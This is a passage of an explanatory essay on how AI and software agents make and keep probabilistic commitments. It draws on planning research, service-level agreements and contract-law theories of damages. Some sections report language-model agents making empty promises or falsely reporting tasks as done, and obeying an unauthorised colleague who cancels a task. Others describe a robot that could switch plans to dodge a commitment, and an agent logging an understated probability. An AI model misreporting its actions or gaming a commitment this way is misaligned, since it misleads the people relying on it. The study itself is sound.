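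Adding the two values gives both sides equal weight. Durfee and Singh note that a self-interested agent might put its own value first, and a subordinate agent might put the user's first.

### When the agent's own costs change

In the gate example, a crowd may gather near the switch and make it undesirable for the robot to stay there. The crowd does not change what the robot can do, so the robot can always keep its commitment by carrying on as planned. Durfee and Singh also let it change course, as long as it could have chosen the new policy at the start and still met the promised probability.

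A weaker commitment gives a robot more room to leave after a failed first try. A robot that committed to a 0.91 probability of success by step 5 has to press again, but one that committed to 0.75 could leave in about three-quarters of such cases. One planning method did best by committing to about 0.75, although 0.91 was possible.

The agent can also allow for a change of mind in the probability itself. In a simpler version of the example, the switch always works, but there is a 50% chance that a crowd will gather. An open gate is worth 3 to the human. The table follows from the values Durfee and Singh give for each case, rounded to one decimal place. (They put the robot's average for always opening the gate at −3, but their own figures for the two cases average −2. The best plan is the same either way.)

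| Robot's plan | Robot's value without a crowd | Robot's value with a crowd | Robot's average | Human's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always open the gate | 1.0 | −5.0 | −2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Open it only if there is no crowd | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Never open it | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The robot's best commitment is 0.5, even though the switch never fails, because that is the chance that the robot will still think the gate worth opening. The human can plan around this number just as well as if the switch were faulty. But the number doesn't show that the robot may choose not to open the gate, just as the supplier's 64% didn't show that it was willing to lend out the truck. If the supplier had committed to 0.8, the best chance it could offer, it would have had to keep the truck.

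An agent that is allowed to change plans midway can cheat. For example, a robot might commit to opening a gate with probability 0.5 and plan to open it if a coin lands heads. If the coin lands heads, the robot switches to a plan of opening the gate on tails, which would also have given 0.5 from the start, and leaves the gate shut. If the coin lands tails, it keeps its original plan and the gate still stays shut. The robot can therefore always claim to have a suitable plan without ever opening the gate.

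Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Semantics and algorithms for trustworthy commitment achievement under model uncertainty*, found that their earlier rule for changing plans had gaps that a dishonest agent could exploit. Their revised rule requires any new plan to offer at least the same chance of success as the existing plan does from the point the agent has reached. After heads, that chance is 1, so the robot has to open the gate. After a failed first try under the 0.91 commitment, it is 0.7, so the robot has to try again.

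Zhang and colleagues also tested whether committing to a probability is better than forecasting one or committing fully. In their simulated maze, wind from an open door makes it hard for one agent to reach its goal. Another agent, the provider, can walk over and shut the door but may lose reward by doing so. After one step, the provider learns which of three equally likely situations it is in, and the walk is worthwhile for the provider itself in only one of them. A provider that follows only its own interests can therefore forecast a one-in-three chance of shutting the door.

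| What the provider offers | Provider's reward | Recipient's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forecast of 1/3 | 9.17 | 4.33 | 13.50 |
| A commitment of 0.7 | 8.62 | 7.79 | 16.41 |
| A full commitment | 4.90 | 10.61 | 15.51 |

The forecast does worst because it gives the provider no reason to help when helping would lower its own reward. The 0.7 commitment has the highest total reward, about 6% above the full commitment. But the recipient does best under the full commitment, so a buyer offered 0.7 by a supplier that could guarantee delivery would have good reason to object without compensation. If the rewards were money, the provider could pay the recipient 2.82 to cover its loss and still be 0.90 better off than under the full commitment.

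### Finding a good commitment by asking

Agents often don't know what a commitment is worth to the other side. *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments* proposes that the provider send a short list of commitments it could keep, along with what each is worth to the provider. The recipient adds its own value to each and picks the one with the highest total.

The supplier could offer any probability up to the highest it can achieve, but it needs to consider only a few. Suppose it serves the buyer whose backup is worth 30 and for whom preparing brings in 100*p* − 40. The supplier can offer 0.6 at no extra cost. Keeping its truck free raises the probability to 0.8 and costs 8, and adding a standby driver raises it to 0.9 and costs another 12. After these costs, the combined value to buyer and supplier is 30 at 0.6, 32 at 0.8 and 30 at 0.9.

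The supplier could also reach 0.7 by keeping the truck free half the time, at an average cost of 4. The buyer would still get only 30, so the total would fall to 26. Between two of the supplier's steps, its cost rises in a straight line, while the buyer's value follows a straight line or bends upwards, so the total cannot peak partway between them. The paper proves this in general for the commitments it studies, so the provider needs to search only the two ends of the range and the probabilities at which its own cost starts to rise faster.

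On randomly generated problems, this left about 10 probabilities to consider for each deadline. An evenly spaced grid needed about 37 to find comparably good offers.

The researchers also tried the method in a simulated kitchen adapted from the video game *Overcooked*. A chef must chop a tomato and put it on a plate while watching a pot that may boil. A waiter must deliver the tomato without neglecting a customer. The chef commits to having the tomato ready by a certain time with a certain probability, knowing only that the waiter's situation is one of ten possibilities.

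The experiment covered 50 versions of the kitchen and used a scale on which 0 was the result with no commitment and 100 was the result of a single planner that could see everything. The agents scored 99.6 when the chef offered two commitments and 99.8 when it offered five. Random commitments scored only 14.5, so the benefit came largely from choosing the right commitment. The test favoured the method, though, because the waiter's true situation was always on the chef's list and both agents reported their values honestly. A supplier that exaggerated its costs, for example, could steer a buyer towards a weaker commitment.

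### What the recipient can see

The main objection to judging policies is that recipients see only outcomes. If the gate stays shut, the robot may have tried twice and been unlucky, or it may never have gone near the switch. For this reason, Munindar Singh warns against putting private policies into commitments. He asks how anyone would know whether a merchant had kept a commitment to send the oldest cello string in its stock.

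In their later paper *On the Trustworthy Fulfillment of Commitments*, Durfee and Singh reply by comparing the agent to a doctor. A doctor whose patient does not recover has not betrayed the patient's trust if she followed proper standards of care. In a dispute, an independent expert can review each of her decisions. Durfee and Singh suggest that a certifying body might examine and approve the way a software agent makes decisions.

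Munindar Singh accepts something similar within organisations. He says that a paramedic who gives the recommended drug and dose has done the right thing, even if the patient dies. But an organisation sets its own procedures and can ask its staff what they did, which a buyer dealing with a stranger's agent usually can't do. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues still listed as an open question how easily others could verify an agent's good faith from its outcomes without seeing its decisions.

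AI agents could be easier to inspect than doctors because a company can log every action its software takes. But the supplier would have to let someone see the log, and even a complete log records only what happened. If the gate opens on the first try, the log won't show whether the robot would have tried again. A certifier could test that by running the agent many times in simulation. A buyer without access to the log or the agent can use a long record to help detect overstated probabilities, but not to determine whether the supplier kept its commitment on a particular Friday.

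### From planning models to language models

All this assumes the agent can calculate its chances. Durfee and Singh gave their robot an accurate model of how its actions affect the world. If its switch actually worked only 40% of the time, two tries would succeed with probability 0.64, and a robot that believed the 0.7 figure would commit to far more than it could deliver. They left open what an agent should do if it discovers such an error midway. It may be unable to restore the original probability, but letting it choose any new plan would make the commitment meaningless.

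The 2020 work by Zhang and colleagues covers agents that start with several possible models and know how likely each is to be true. The agent updates those likelihoods as it learns, and any new plan must do at least as well as the existing one, judged by the agent's current beliefs. This standard is looser than the one in *Minimizing Maximum Regret*, where the stated probability must hold under every model.

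These calculations can be slow even for small problems. In a simulated rover problem with two rocks, planning eight steps ahead for everything the rover might learn took 710 seconds. Looking three steps ahead and planning again after every step took 34 seconds and earned slightly more.

Recipients also need to fill in what a commitment leaves out. An 80% chance by Friday doesn't tell the buyer how likely the parts are to arrive on Thursday, or on Saturday if they miss the deadline. The recipients in the querying experiments assumed that help would come at the deadline or not at all. Zhang, Durfee and Singh found in *Modeling Probabilistic Commitments for Maintenance Is Inherently Harder than for Achievement* that such gaps cause more trouble when the provider commits to keeping something as it is, such as keeping a road open, than when it commits to bringing something about.

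Recent research on language-model agents has mostly studied the older relation between debtor and creditor. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen et al., 2026) studies promises such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that will not run again until the user writes. It calls a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or setup could carry it out. With no tools and no information about when they would run, four small open models made an empty promise or falsely reported an action as done in 45.9% of responses, compared with 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model.

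Like Durfee and Singh, Tang and colleagues assess a promise without waiting for its outcome. They check whether the promise is possible when the agent makes it and whether the agent makes the required tool call. But their test of possibility is yes or no, so a promise to open the gate would pass whether the switch worked nine times in ten or one time in ten.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen et al., 2026) tests whether models respect the right of the person they made a promise to to release them from it. In a team chat, an assistant promises someone that it will do a task later, and then that person or a colleague cancels the request. With no stated policy on who could cancel, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs when an ordinary colleague told it to. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B made the opposite error. When the person it had promised cancelled, it often acknowledged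 the message but still did the task in 69% of runs. Having the agents keep a written ledger of their commitments stopped this error in four of five models. An agent that loses track of whether it still has to do a task is unlikely to keep the chance of delivery at 80% for a week.

*GenCoord* (2026) comes closer to separating the agent's conduct from the result. Its agents tell each other which sequences of actions they will carry out. The researchers check whether the agents carried them out and, separately, whether they completed the task.

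Neither Tang and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues include a probability in their definition of a commitment. Adding one would be difficult with the methods above, because a language model doesn't usually come with a list of possible situations and the odds of moving between them. In their later paper, Durfee and Singh sketch an alternative for agents that work with ordinary plans. Such an agent could commit to carrying out one of a set of plans, with a probability equal to the success rate of the least reliable plan in the set. If a supplier's truck arrives on time in 80% of weeks and a courier in 90%, an agent free to use either could commit to an 80% chance of on-time delivery. The company could take those figures from its delivery records and block the agent from using any plan outside the set.

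## Committing when no reliable probability is available

Delivery records are little help to a supplier that is about to ship parts through an unfamiliar port during a political crisis. Suppose its agent can describe three ways the week might go. If customs works normally, the parts have a 0.9 chance of arriving by Friday. If officials inspect more cargo than usual, the chance is 0.8, and if the dockers strike, it is 0.5. The agent has no good basis for estimating how likely each scenario is. This is a fairly mild case of deep uncertainty, because the agent can list the possibilities.

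The agent could weight the three models equally and report their average, (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.73. That is above the buyer's threshold of 0.7, so the buyer would prepare. If the agent reported the lowest figure, 0.5, the buyer would take the backup.

| Buyer's choice | Normal week (0.9) | Inspections (0.8) | Strike (0.5) | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 50 | 40 | 10 | 33.3 |
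| Backup | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The "73%" depends on weights that nobody knows, although it sounds like a figure from hundreds of deliveries. If the strike gets more than about 43% of the weight and the other two models share the rest equally, the average drops below 0.7. If the agent instead lists two different kinds of strike, each with a 0.5 chance of delivery, and weights the four models equally, the average drops to 0.675. In either case, the buyer would switch to its backup even though nothing about the port has changed. If there is a strike, a buyer who heard "73%" is no better off than one who heard a promise, because both prepare and get an average of 10, when the backup would have brought 30.

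For a buyer that orders once and knows nothing about the port, it is reasonable to reply that it has to act on something, and that any choice amounts to some guess about the weights. But this buyer may know more about the dockers than the supplier does, and it can't tell from "73%" that the dockers matter. The error can also repeat. If a strike lasts ten weeks, a buyer that keeps relying on 73% ends up 200 worse off, on average, than one that uses its backup.

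### A probability that holds under every model

A cautious agent would follow the rule from *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* and commit only to a probability that holds under every model it has not ruled out. For the supplier, the highest such probability is 0.5 if it ships through the port. If an air courier would deliver with probability 0.75 whatever happened at the port, the supplier could use the courier and commit to 0.75. The two options have nearly the same average delivery probability across the three models, but shipping through the port could leave the buyer with a probability as low as 0.5.

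Because of this caution, a buyer told "at least 50%" takes its backup and gives up 20 in a normal week. The figure is also a badly calibrated forecast. If the three kinds of week were equally common, an agent that always said 50% would deliver about 73% of the time.

"Every model" also excludes anything the agent left off its list. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in March 2026 drones struck data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain belonging to AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what AWS had designed its services there to withstand, and that AWS could not restore data that customers held only in that region. Adding such disasters to the list doesn't solve the problem, because once the supplier includes a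 model in which the port closes completely, it can't commit to any probability above zero for goods that go through that port. Somebody has to judge which possibilities are too remote to count, and the rule does not help with that.

### Choosing a plan without weights

Several plans may satisfy the commitment, and without weights the agent can't pick the one with the best average. *Minimizing Maximum Regret* has it compare regrets instead. For each model *k*, let *U*\*(*k*) be the most the agent could earn in that model while keeping its commitment, and let *U*(π, *k*) be what a given policy π would earn. The regret of π in that model is

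*U*\*(*k*) − *U*(π, *k*).

The agent picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all the models. *Regret-Based Multi-Agent Coordination with Uncertain Task Rewards* (2013) applies this criterion to first responders, who usually know very little about their tasks when a disaster happens.

If the buyer also used this rule, preparing and the backup would tie, although preparing had the higher average and the backup had the higher minimum. Each has a maximum regret of 20, preparing in a strike and the backup in a normal week. If the buyer can split its production line and do half of each, its maximum regret falls to 10.

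The method was tested on a small problem with two states, A and B. The agent can move between them for no reward, or stay and choose between an action with a known reward (2 in A, 3 in B) and one with an unknown reward (1, 3 or 5 in A, and 0, 2 or 4 in B). It has committed to being in A at the end with probability 1. The table gives the maximum regret for runs of different lengths.

| How the agent plans | 5 steps | 9 steps | 13 steps |
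|---|---|---|---|
| Picks among plans that are each ideal for one model | 7 | 19 | 31 |
| Minimises regret one step at a time | 5 | 13 | 21 |
| Minimises maximum regret but ignores what it learns | 6 | 15 | 22 |
| Minimises maximum regret and uses what it learns | 3 | 5 | 5 |

In the longer runs, the agent in the last row tries each unknown action once, then uses the best action it has found and returns to A in time. If both unknown actions turn out to have their lowest possible payoffs, trying them reduces the agent's total by 5, however long the run. The supplier could do something similar by sending a test package through the port on Monday, while it still has time to book the courier.

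In a second test, the agent committed to reaching a certain square with probability 0.6 in a maze with an unknown number of slippery squares. Learning helped less reliably here, and plans that allowed for more steps of learning sometimes had higher regret. The solver could not produce randomized plans, which can do better when the promised probability is below 1. Replanning along the way was more robust than fixing one plan at the start.

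All of this concerns the agent's own reward. Any plan that keeps the commitment gives the buyer the same guarantee. If that guarantee is 50%, the buyer still takes its backup, so the supplier may do better to offer something other than a single number.

### Ranges and conditions

"Between 50% and 90%" is more honest than "73%", and it is enough for some buyers. Whichever model is correct, a buyer with a threshold of 0.4 can prepare, and one with a threshold of 0.95 can take its backup. A buyer with a threshold of 0.7 learns only that the supplier can't settle the question. A range is also easy to abuse, since an agent that says "between 10% and 95%" will hardly ever be wrong. Naming the models would be more useful, as in "90% in a normal week, 80% with extra inspections, 50% in a strike." The buyer could then call the port and ask about the strike.

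A conditional promise goes further by excluding the strike from the supplier's commitment. For example, the supplier might say, "If the dockers are working on Wednesday, we commit to at least an 80% chance of delivery by Friday." Both remaining models give probabilities that satisfy this commitment and exceed the buyer's threshold. However, the buyer has to monitor the condition and wait until Wednesday to prepare. If it can't wait that long, the condition is of little use.

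*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) lists three problems with contracts of this kind. First, the parties often don't know every event that could matter, and programming the ones they know into an agent takes a lot of work. Second, events combine, so ten yes-or-no events produce 1,024 possible situations. Third, sometimes only one side can see whether an event has happened, and it may have a reason to lie. Anyone can check whether the dockers are on strike, but the buyer would have to take the supplier's word that a driver was ill.

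Durfee and Singh add that a condition can make a commitment worthless, as in "we will deliver unless another customer offers more".

### A price for withdrawal

Sandholm and Lesser propose that the contract should instead set a price each side can pay to leave, for any reason. They call this a levelled commitment contract, because a higher price means a firmer commitment. Nobody has to list future events or prove that they happened.

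Such a contract can make deals possible that a binding one can't. In one of their examples, a customer wants to hire a worker for a job. The customer may later find someone else at a price anywhere from 0 to 100, all equally likely, so waiting would cost 50 on average. The worker may later get another offer anywhere from 0 to 110, worth 55 on average. No binding price suits both, because the customer won't pay more than 50 and the worker won't take less than 55. But if they agree on 52.5 and let the customer leave by paying 30 and the worker by paying 20, the customer's average cost falls to about 45.8 and the worker's average income rises to about 61.7.

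The worker has to decide first and sometimes stays despite having a better offer. Any offer above 72.5 would beat the contract even after the worker pays 20 to leave, but the worker stays unless the offer is above about 87. This is because there is a 22.5% chance that the customer will leave, in which case the worker collects 30 and can also take the other offer. Such waiting means that some contracts survive even though the two sides would jointly be better off ending them. Even so, Sandholm and Lesser show that the option to leave can raise both sides' expected payoffs.

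The worker can calculate that 22.5% only because the example assumes that both sides know how likely each outside offer is. Without that assumption, Durfee and Singh's objection to buy-out penalties applies, because a recipient usually can't see inside the other agent to judge how likely it is to pay and leave, and under deep uncertainty the agent itself may not know. Sandholm and Lesser find that when both sides face uncertain offers, one side's mistaken beliefs can hurt the other.

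A large enough payment gets round this objection. Suppose the supplier has to pay the buyer an amount *d* whenever the parts don't arrive, whatever the reason. Preparing then beats the backup when

100*p* − 40 + *d*(1 − *p*) > 30, or *p* > (70 − *d*) / (100 − *d*).

With a payment of 20, the buyer's threshold falls from 0.7 to 0.625, and the buyer still needs to know whether there will be a strike. With a payment of 40, the threshold is 0.5, so preparing is at least as good as the backup under all three models, and the buyer no longer needs a probability. The supplier now bears the uncertainty, paying an average of 4 in a normal week and 20 in a strike, and may not want the job on those terms. The arrangement also fails if the supplier can't pay.

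Sandholm and Lesser suggest that the penalty for leaving a contract could rise over time, mainly to stop agents from endlessly leaving and remaking contracts. A rising penalty would also suit the buyer, because a supplier that pulls out on Monday does much less damage than one that pulls out on Thursday.

### Warnings and updates

Even an agent that can't estimate its chance of delivery can promise to report what it learns. Durfee and Singh mention an existing convention in multi-agent systems that requires an agent to inform those who depend on it if it can't keep a commitment. The supplier could promise to check the port on Wednesday morning and report by noon. The supplier controls whether it does this. The buyer can also easily see whether it has, which is not the case with a promise to try.

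The value of a warning depends on when it comes. If the buyer hears about a strike before it spends anything, it can choose the better option under each model and get 50, 40 or 30, depending on the model. If it hears after spending 40 on preparation, carrying on is still worth 50 on average (a 0.5 chance of 100), compared with 30 from the backup, so the warning doesn't change its choice. The supplier's agent therefore has to ask when the buyer must start spending, and promise to warn it by a specific time before then.

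Regular updates may also contain little that the recipient can use. During a large outage of Microsoft's email and office services in November 2026, Microsoft kept posting updates, but more than 30 hours after it began investigating, it still had not estimated when it would fully fix the problem (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Outage*). Customers needed that estimate to decide whether to set up a substitute, though an invented one could have been worse than none.

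Some promises cover what the promisor will disclose after a failure. AWS commits to publishing a summary after major failures, explaining the causes and what it has done about them, and to keeping the summary available for at least five years. The summary doesn't help customers during an outage, but it helps them judge how much to rely on the service in future.

### Service levels

A service-level agreement sets a standard for performance over a period, usually with some compensation if the provider falls short. The *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) covers Bedrock, an AWS service through which companies run AI models. AWS agrees to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep Bedrock available 99.9% of the time each month in each region. If availability falls below that level, customers can claim part of that month's charges as credit. The downtimes below assume a 30-day month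 and a complete failure.

| Monthly uptime | Downtime | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 99.0% to just under 99.9% | More than 43 minutes, up to 7.2 hours | 10% |
| 95.0% to just under 99.0% | More than 7.2 hours, up to 36 hours | 25% |
| Below 95.0% | More than 36 hours | 100% |

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an event in Virginia in October 2025 that lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes and affected different services at different times. If a customer that used Bedrock around the clock had lost every request for that long, its uptime for the month would have been about 98.05%. On a bill of $1,000, it could have claimed $250 off future bills.

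The way AWS measures uptime matters as much as the percentage. It divides the month into five-minute intervals, calculates the share of the customer's requests that succeed in each, and averages the results. An interval with no requests counts as fully available. If a company's agent used Bedrock for one hour a day and every request failed all month, its measured uptime would still be 23/24, or 95.8%, and the company's credit would be 25%.

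So "99.9%" is the level below which AWS owes credit, not the chance that Bedrock will work when a customer needs it, and AWS could choose that level for commercial reasons. Even so, a promise of credit is a firmer commitment than a target. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) announces an option that "targets 99.5% uptime", wording that does not by itself oblige AWS to give customers anything if it misses the target.

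The agreement excludes failures caused by anything outside AWS's reasonable control or by software that repeatedly crashes a model. Customers have to file a claim, with logs of the failed requests, by the end of the second billing cycle after the incident. The credit is all they can get unless another agreement provides otherwise.

Credits depend on what the customer paid, which may have little to do with what it lost. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, puts the Microsoft outage at just under a day for some customers. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft May Give Business Customers Money For 36-Hour Outage* reported that businesses could claim credits of 25%, 50% or 100%. A small business's credit is often worth only a few dollars, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage credits* (2026). Haranas reports that Microsoft's partners put customers' total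 losses in the millions.

The supplier could offer a service level of its own, such as delivery on at least eight Fridays in ten, and refund a quarter of its fees if it falls short. This would suit a buyer that orders every week, but a buyer with a single order has no average to rely on. If the supplier excludes strikes as outside its control, the buyer bears the one risk neither side could estimate.

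*AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) proposes a machine-readable language for agreements about AI agents that combines several of these devices. An agreement can state conditions that must hold before a guarantee applies, and each measure comes with a figure for its uncertainty, because an AI model may respond differently to the same request. The language also measures drift by comparing an agent's recent average with its average over the period just before. A supplier could warn the buyer when that measure drops, before the agent's performance falls below the agreed level.

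## Reliance on a commitment and who pays when it fails

AWS bases its credits on what a customer paid, whereas a court compensating someone for a broken promise usually starts from what that person lost. Lawyers have three ways of measuring that loss. Even before anything goes wrong, the choice of measure affects how much the buyer relies on a delivery and how hard the supplier tries to deliver.

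### Three measures of loss

*The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages* (Fuller and Perdue, 1936) names three interests a court can protect. The restitution interest covers what the recipient has handed to the promisor, such as a deposit. The reliance interest covers the harm the recipient suffered by acting on the promise, so reliance damages put the recipient back where they were before the promise. The expectation interest covers the value of the promise itself, so expectation damages put the recipient where they would have been if the promisor had kept it.

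Suppose the buyer prepares, the parts never arrive, and it has not yet paid for them. The buyer has lost 40. It would have gained 60 had the parts arrived, so expectation damages are 100. Its restitution interest is zero because the supplier has received nothing. Putting the buyer where it would have been without the promise takes 70, which covers the 40 it spent and the backup worth 30 that it gave up. Reliance damages are harder to settle because Fuller and Perdue's definition of reliance includes forgone opportunities like this backup, but they left open whether courts should compensate buyers for them.

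An illustration from the Restatement, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Remedies*, gives figures for all three interests. A builder agrees to do $90,000 of work for $100,000, and the owner cancels after the builder has spent $60,000 and received nothing. The builder's expectation interest is $70,000, which is the price less the $30,000 it no longer has to spend. Its reliance interest is $60,000. Its restitution interest is $40,000 if the unfinished building is worth that much to the owner.

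Fuller and Perdue thought courts had the most reason to protect restitution and the least to protect expectation. They found it odd to "compensate" a plaintiff by "giving him something he never had". Yet expectation damages are the normal rule for broken contracts, and Fuller and Perdue offered two main reasons why.

Forgone opportunities are hard to prove. A doctor who charges the full fee for a missed appointment is recovering what another patient would have paid, though the charge looks like a claim to the promised fee. In a perfect market, the value of the promise and the reliance loss are equal. If a second supplier would have promised the same parts and delivered them, the buyer gave up 60 and spent 40, so its reliance loss is also 100.

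The other reason is that agreements achieve little unless people act on them, and people would hesitate to act if they had to prove every cost afterwards. Courts therefore enforce business agreements even when nobody has relied on them. Fuller and Perdue compare this to fining a driver who runs a red light when no other vehicle is in sight.

### Promises that bind because someone relied on them

Courts mostly enforce bargains, in which each side gives something for the other's promise. In *Kirksey v. Kirksey*, a man invited his brother's widow to move about sixty miles with her children and promised her a place to raise them. Two years later he made her leave. The court treated his promise as a gift and awarded her nothing.

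People in her position have another route, called promissory estoppel. Under Section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel*, a promise binds if the promisor should reasonably expect someone to act or refrain from acting because of it, someone does, and injustice can be avoided only by enforcing it. The Michigan farmers who passed up the federal buy-out invoked this doctrine against their bank.

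A court may limit the remedy "as justice requires", often to what the person lost by relying on the promise. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a distributor mistakenly tells an applicant that a radio manufacturer has accepted him as a dealer and will send at least 30 radios. He spends $1,150 preparing, but no radios come. The distributor owes him the $1,150 but not his lost profit. In a variation, the distributor gives the false information deliberately, with the manufacturer's approval, and makes the applicant buy out a deceased dealer. The manufacturer then owes the lost profit too. An AI agent that wrongly reports its principal's decision is in much the same position as the mistaken distributor.

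Fuller and Perdue reprint a 1920s debate about an uncle who promises $1,000 to Johnny, who then buys a car for $500. The legal scholar Samuel Williston thought the uncle should owe the full $1,000 rather than the $500 Johnny spent, because "Either the promise is binding or it is not."

Conduct can also turn a vague statement into a promise. In *Harvey v. Dow* (2008), parents had spoken loosely of leaving land to their children. Their daughter built a house on it for about $200,000, with her father's help, but her parents refused to sign the land over. The trial judge thought their statements too indefinite to enforce. Maine's highest court set that judgment aside, noting that the judge had not considered the parents' actions along with their statements. A supplier's agent that only forecasts a Friday delivery, then helps the buyer schedule production around it, could run a similar risk.

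### How damages change the buyer's choice

Damages work partly as insurance. The table shows what the buyer gets on average from preparing, if the buyer is sure to collect whatever the supplier owes.

| Damages if the parts do not arrive | Average result of preparing | Buyer prepares when |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100*p* − 40 | *p* is above 0.7 |
| 40 (money spent) | 60*p* | *p* is above 0.5 |
| 70 (money spent and forgone backup) | 30 + 30*p* | always, if there is any chance of delivery |
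| 100 (expectation) | 60 | always |

Damages move money from one side to the other without changing the total. For the two sides together, preparing is worth 100*p* − 40, so it beats the backup, which is worth 30, only when *p* is above 0.7. A buyer that can claim no damages therefore prepares exactly when preparing gives the higher total. When *p* is 0.6, a buyer that can claim 40 in damages still prepares, because it averages 36 instead of 30. The supplier pays an average of 16, so the total is only 20. With expectation damages, the buyer gets 60 and the supplier pays an average of 40, so the total is again 20.

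This is a simple case of what economists call overreliance. *Damage Measures for Breach of Contract* (Shavell, 1980) first developed the theory, which also covers how much a recipient relies. Suppose the buyer could spend another 20 on overtime to raise the value of a successful delivery from 100 to 125. The overtime pays for itself on average only if *p* is above 0.8. But a buyer that will receive 125 either in production or in damages gains 25 for 20 in both cases, so it always orders the overtime. At a probability of 0.75, that wastes 1.25 on average and raises the damages the supplier owes for a missed delivery to 125.

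Shavell nevertheless ranked expectation damages above reliance damages. Both encourage too much reliance, but reliance damages also make it too cheap to break the promise. If another customer offers 60 for the truck on Thursday, a supplier that owes the buyer only 40 in reliance damages accepts, though the delivery is worth 100 to a buyer that has already prepared. The supplier would refuse if it owed 100 in expectation damages. Shavell found that either expectation damages or no damages can be the better rule, since the first gives the supplier better incentives and the second gives the buyer better ones.

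The parties can give both sides the right incentives by agreeing on a fixed payment for late delivery that the supplier owes whether or not the buyer prepared. If that payment is 100, the buyer collects an average of 100(1 − *p*) with either plan, so the payment doesn't affect which plan is better and the threshold returns to 0.7. The supplier still bears the full cost of failing. However, a buyer that took its backup will sometimes collect for a loss it never had, and the supplier will want to charge more to cover this. Courts also sometimes refuse to enforce agreed sums that look excessive.

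Eisenberg and McDonnell (2002), in *Expectation Damages and the Theory of Overreliance*, argue that scholars came to mistake the model for a description of real contracts. They hold that overreliance usually cannot occur, and that where it can, expectation damages do not fully insure the recipient, partly because lawsuits are slow and expensive. If our buyer could count on only 50 of the 100 it was owed, it would prepare only when *p* was above 0.4. That threshold is still too low, but the buyer would again have a reason to ask about the odds.

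### What a supplier does when it owes nothing

Freeing the supplier from liability corrects the buyer's incentives but weakens the supplier's own. In the earlier example, the supplier could deliver with probability 0.6 at no extra cost, spend 8 to keep its truck free and reach 0.8, or spend another 12 on a standby driver and reach 0.9. The table adds these costs to the damages the supplier would pay on average if the buyer prepared.

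| Damages for a missed delivery | Cost at 0.6 | Cost at 0.8 | Cost at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 40 | 16 | 16 | 24 |
| 100 | 40 | 28 | 30 |

With no damages, the supplier does nothing extra. A buyer that realises this takes its backup, and the total is 30. With damages of 40, the supplier neither gains nor loses by keeping the truck free. With damages of 100, it keeps the truck free and does without the standby driver. The total is then 32, the best available.

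Liability also gives the supplier a reason to be accurate. A supplier that profits from every order and owes nothing when it fails to deliver would like the buyer to think delivery is certain. If it must pay 100 for each failure, it has to consider its real odds of delivering before it promises.

Suppose the supplier sells guaranteed delivery for an extra fee. The guarantee raises the buyer's result from 30 to 60, so the buyer will pay up to 30 for it. It costs the supplier an average of 100(1 − *p*), which is below 30 only when *p* is above 0.7. If *p* is 0.8, any fee between 20 and 30 suits both sides. If *p* is 0.6, the supplier would need at least 40, so they make no deal and the buyer uses its backup.

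The supplier does not even need to know the buyer's alternatives. A buyer whose backup is worth 45 would pay at most 15 for the guarantee, which covers the supplier's risk only if the probability of success is above 0.85, the same as that buyer's threshold. An unconditional promise with a price and full liability can therefore guide buyers as well as an honest probability does, but only if the supplier knows its odds and is able to pay. A small firm shipping through the unfamiliar port may do neither.

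### Promises as information

Much of the value of a promise comes from being able to plan around it. Goetz and Scott (1980), in *Enforcing Promises*, treat a promise as "a piece of information about the future". Someone who learns of a coming benefit can plan for it and so gain more than if it arrived unannounced. Goetz and Scott call this extra gain beneficial reliance. If the benefit never comes, the same planning leaves the person worse off, which is detrimental reliance.

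For our buyer, beneficial reliance is worth 30, the difference between 60 from a prepared line and 30 from the backup. Detrimental reliance costs 70. (What someone spent can also overstate the loss. Goetz and Scott imagine a person who spends an extra $25 now because of a promised gift. If the gift falls through, repaying the full $25 would be too much, because the person still got some enjoyment from the spending.)

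Goetz and Scott use these two quantities to work out ideal damages for promises that nobody pays for and the recipient cannot bargain over. If *R* is detrimental reliance, *B* is beneficial reliance and *p* is the promisor's reasonable estimate of the chance of performing, ideal damages are

*D* = *R* − [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × *B*.

The supplier whose chance of delivery is 0.9 in half the weeks and 0.6 in the other half might promise delivery as a favour. The buyer knows only the overall record of 75%, so it always prepares. In a bad week the formula sets damages at 70 − 1.5 × 30 = 25. The supplier fails four times in ten in such weeks, so it pays an average of 10, which is exactly what the buyer loses on average by relying on the promise instead of using the backup. The formula gives zero when the chance of delivery is 0.7, and a negative number in a good week, because the promise then helps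 the buyer on average. Ideally somebody would reward the supplier for making that promise, but this is impractical, so Goetz and Scott would award no damages.

An unlucky buyer in a good week would therefore lose 70 and recover nothing. Goetz and Scott accept this because higher damages would discourage useful promises. If a supplier owed 70 whenever a free promise failed, a promise with a 0.8 probability of being kept would cost it 14 on average. The supplier might then not make the promise, and the buyer would miss an average gain of 10.

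They grant that courts probably couldn't apply the formula, partly because it depends on what the promisor could reasonably have believed at the time. An AI agent could log its estimate when it makes the promise. But a higher estimate means lower damages, so the supplier would gain by having the agent log 0.7 when it believed 0.6. The log would be useful only alongside checks or payments that reward honest probabilities.

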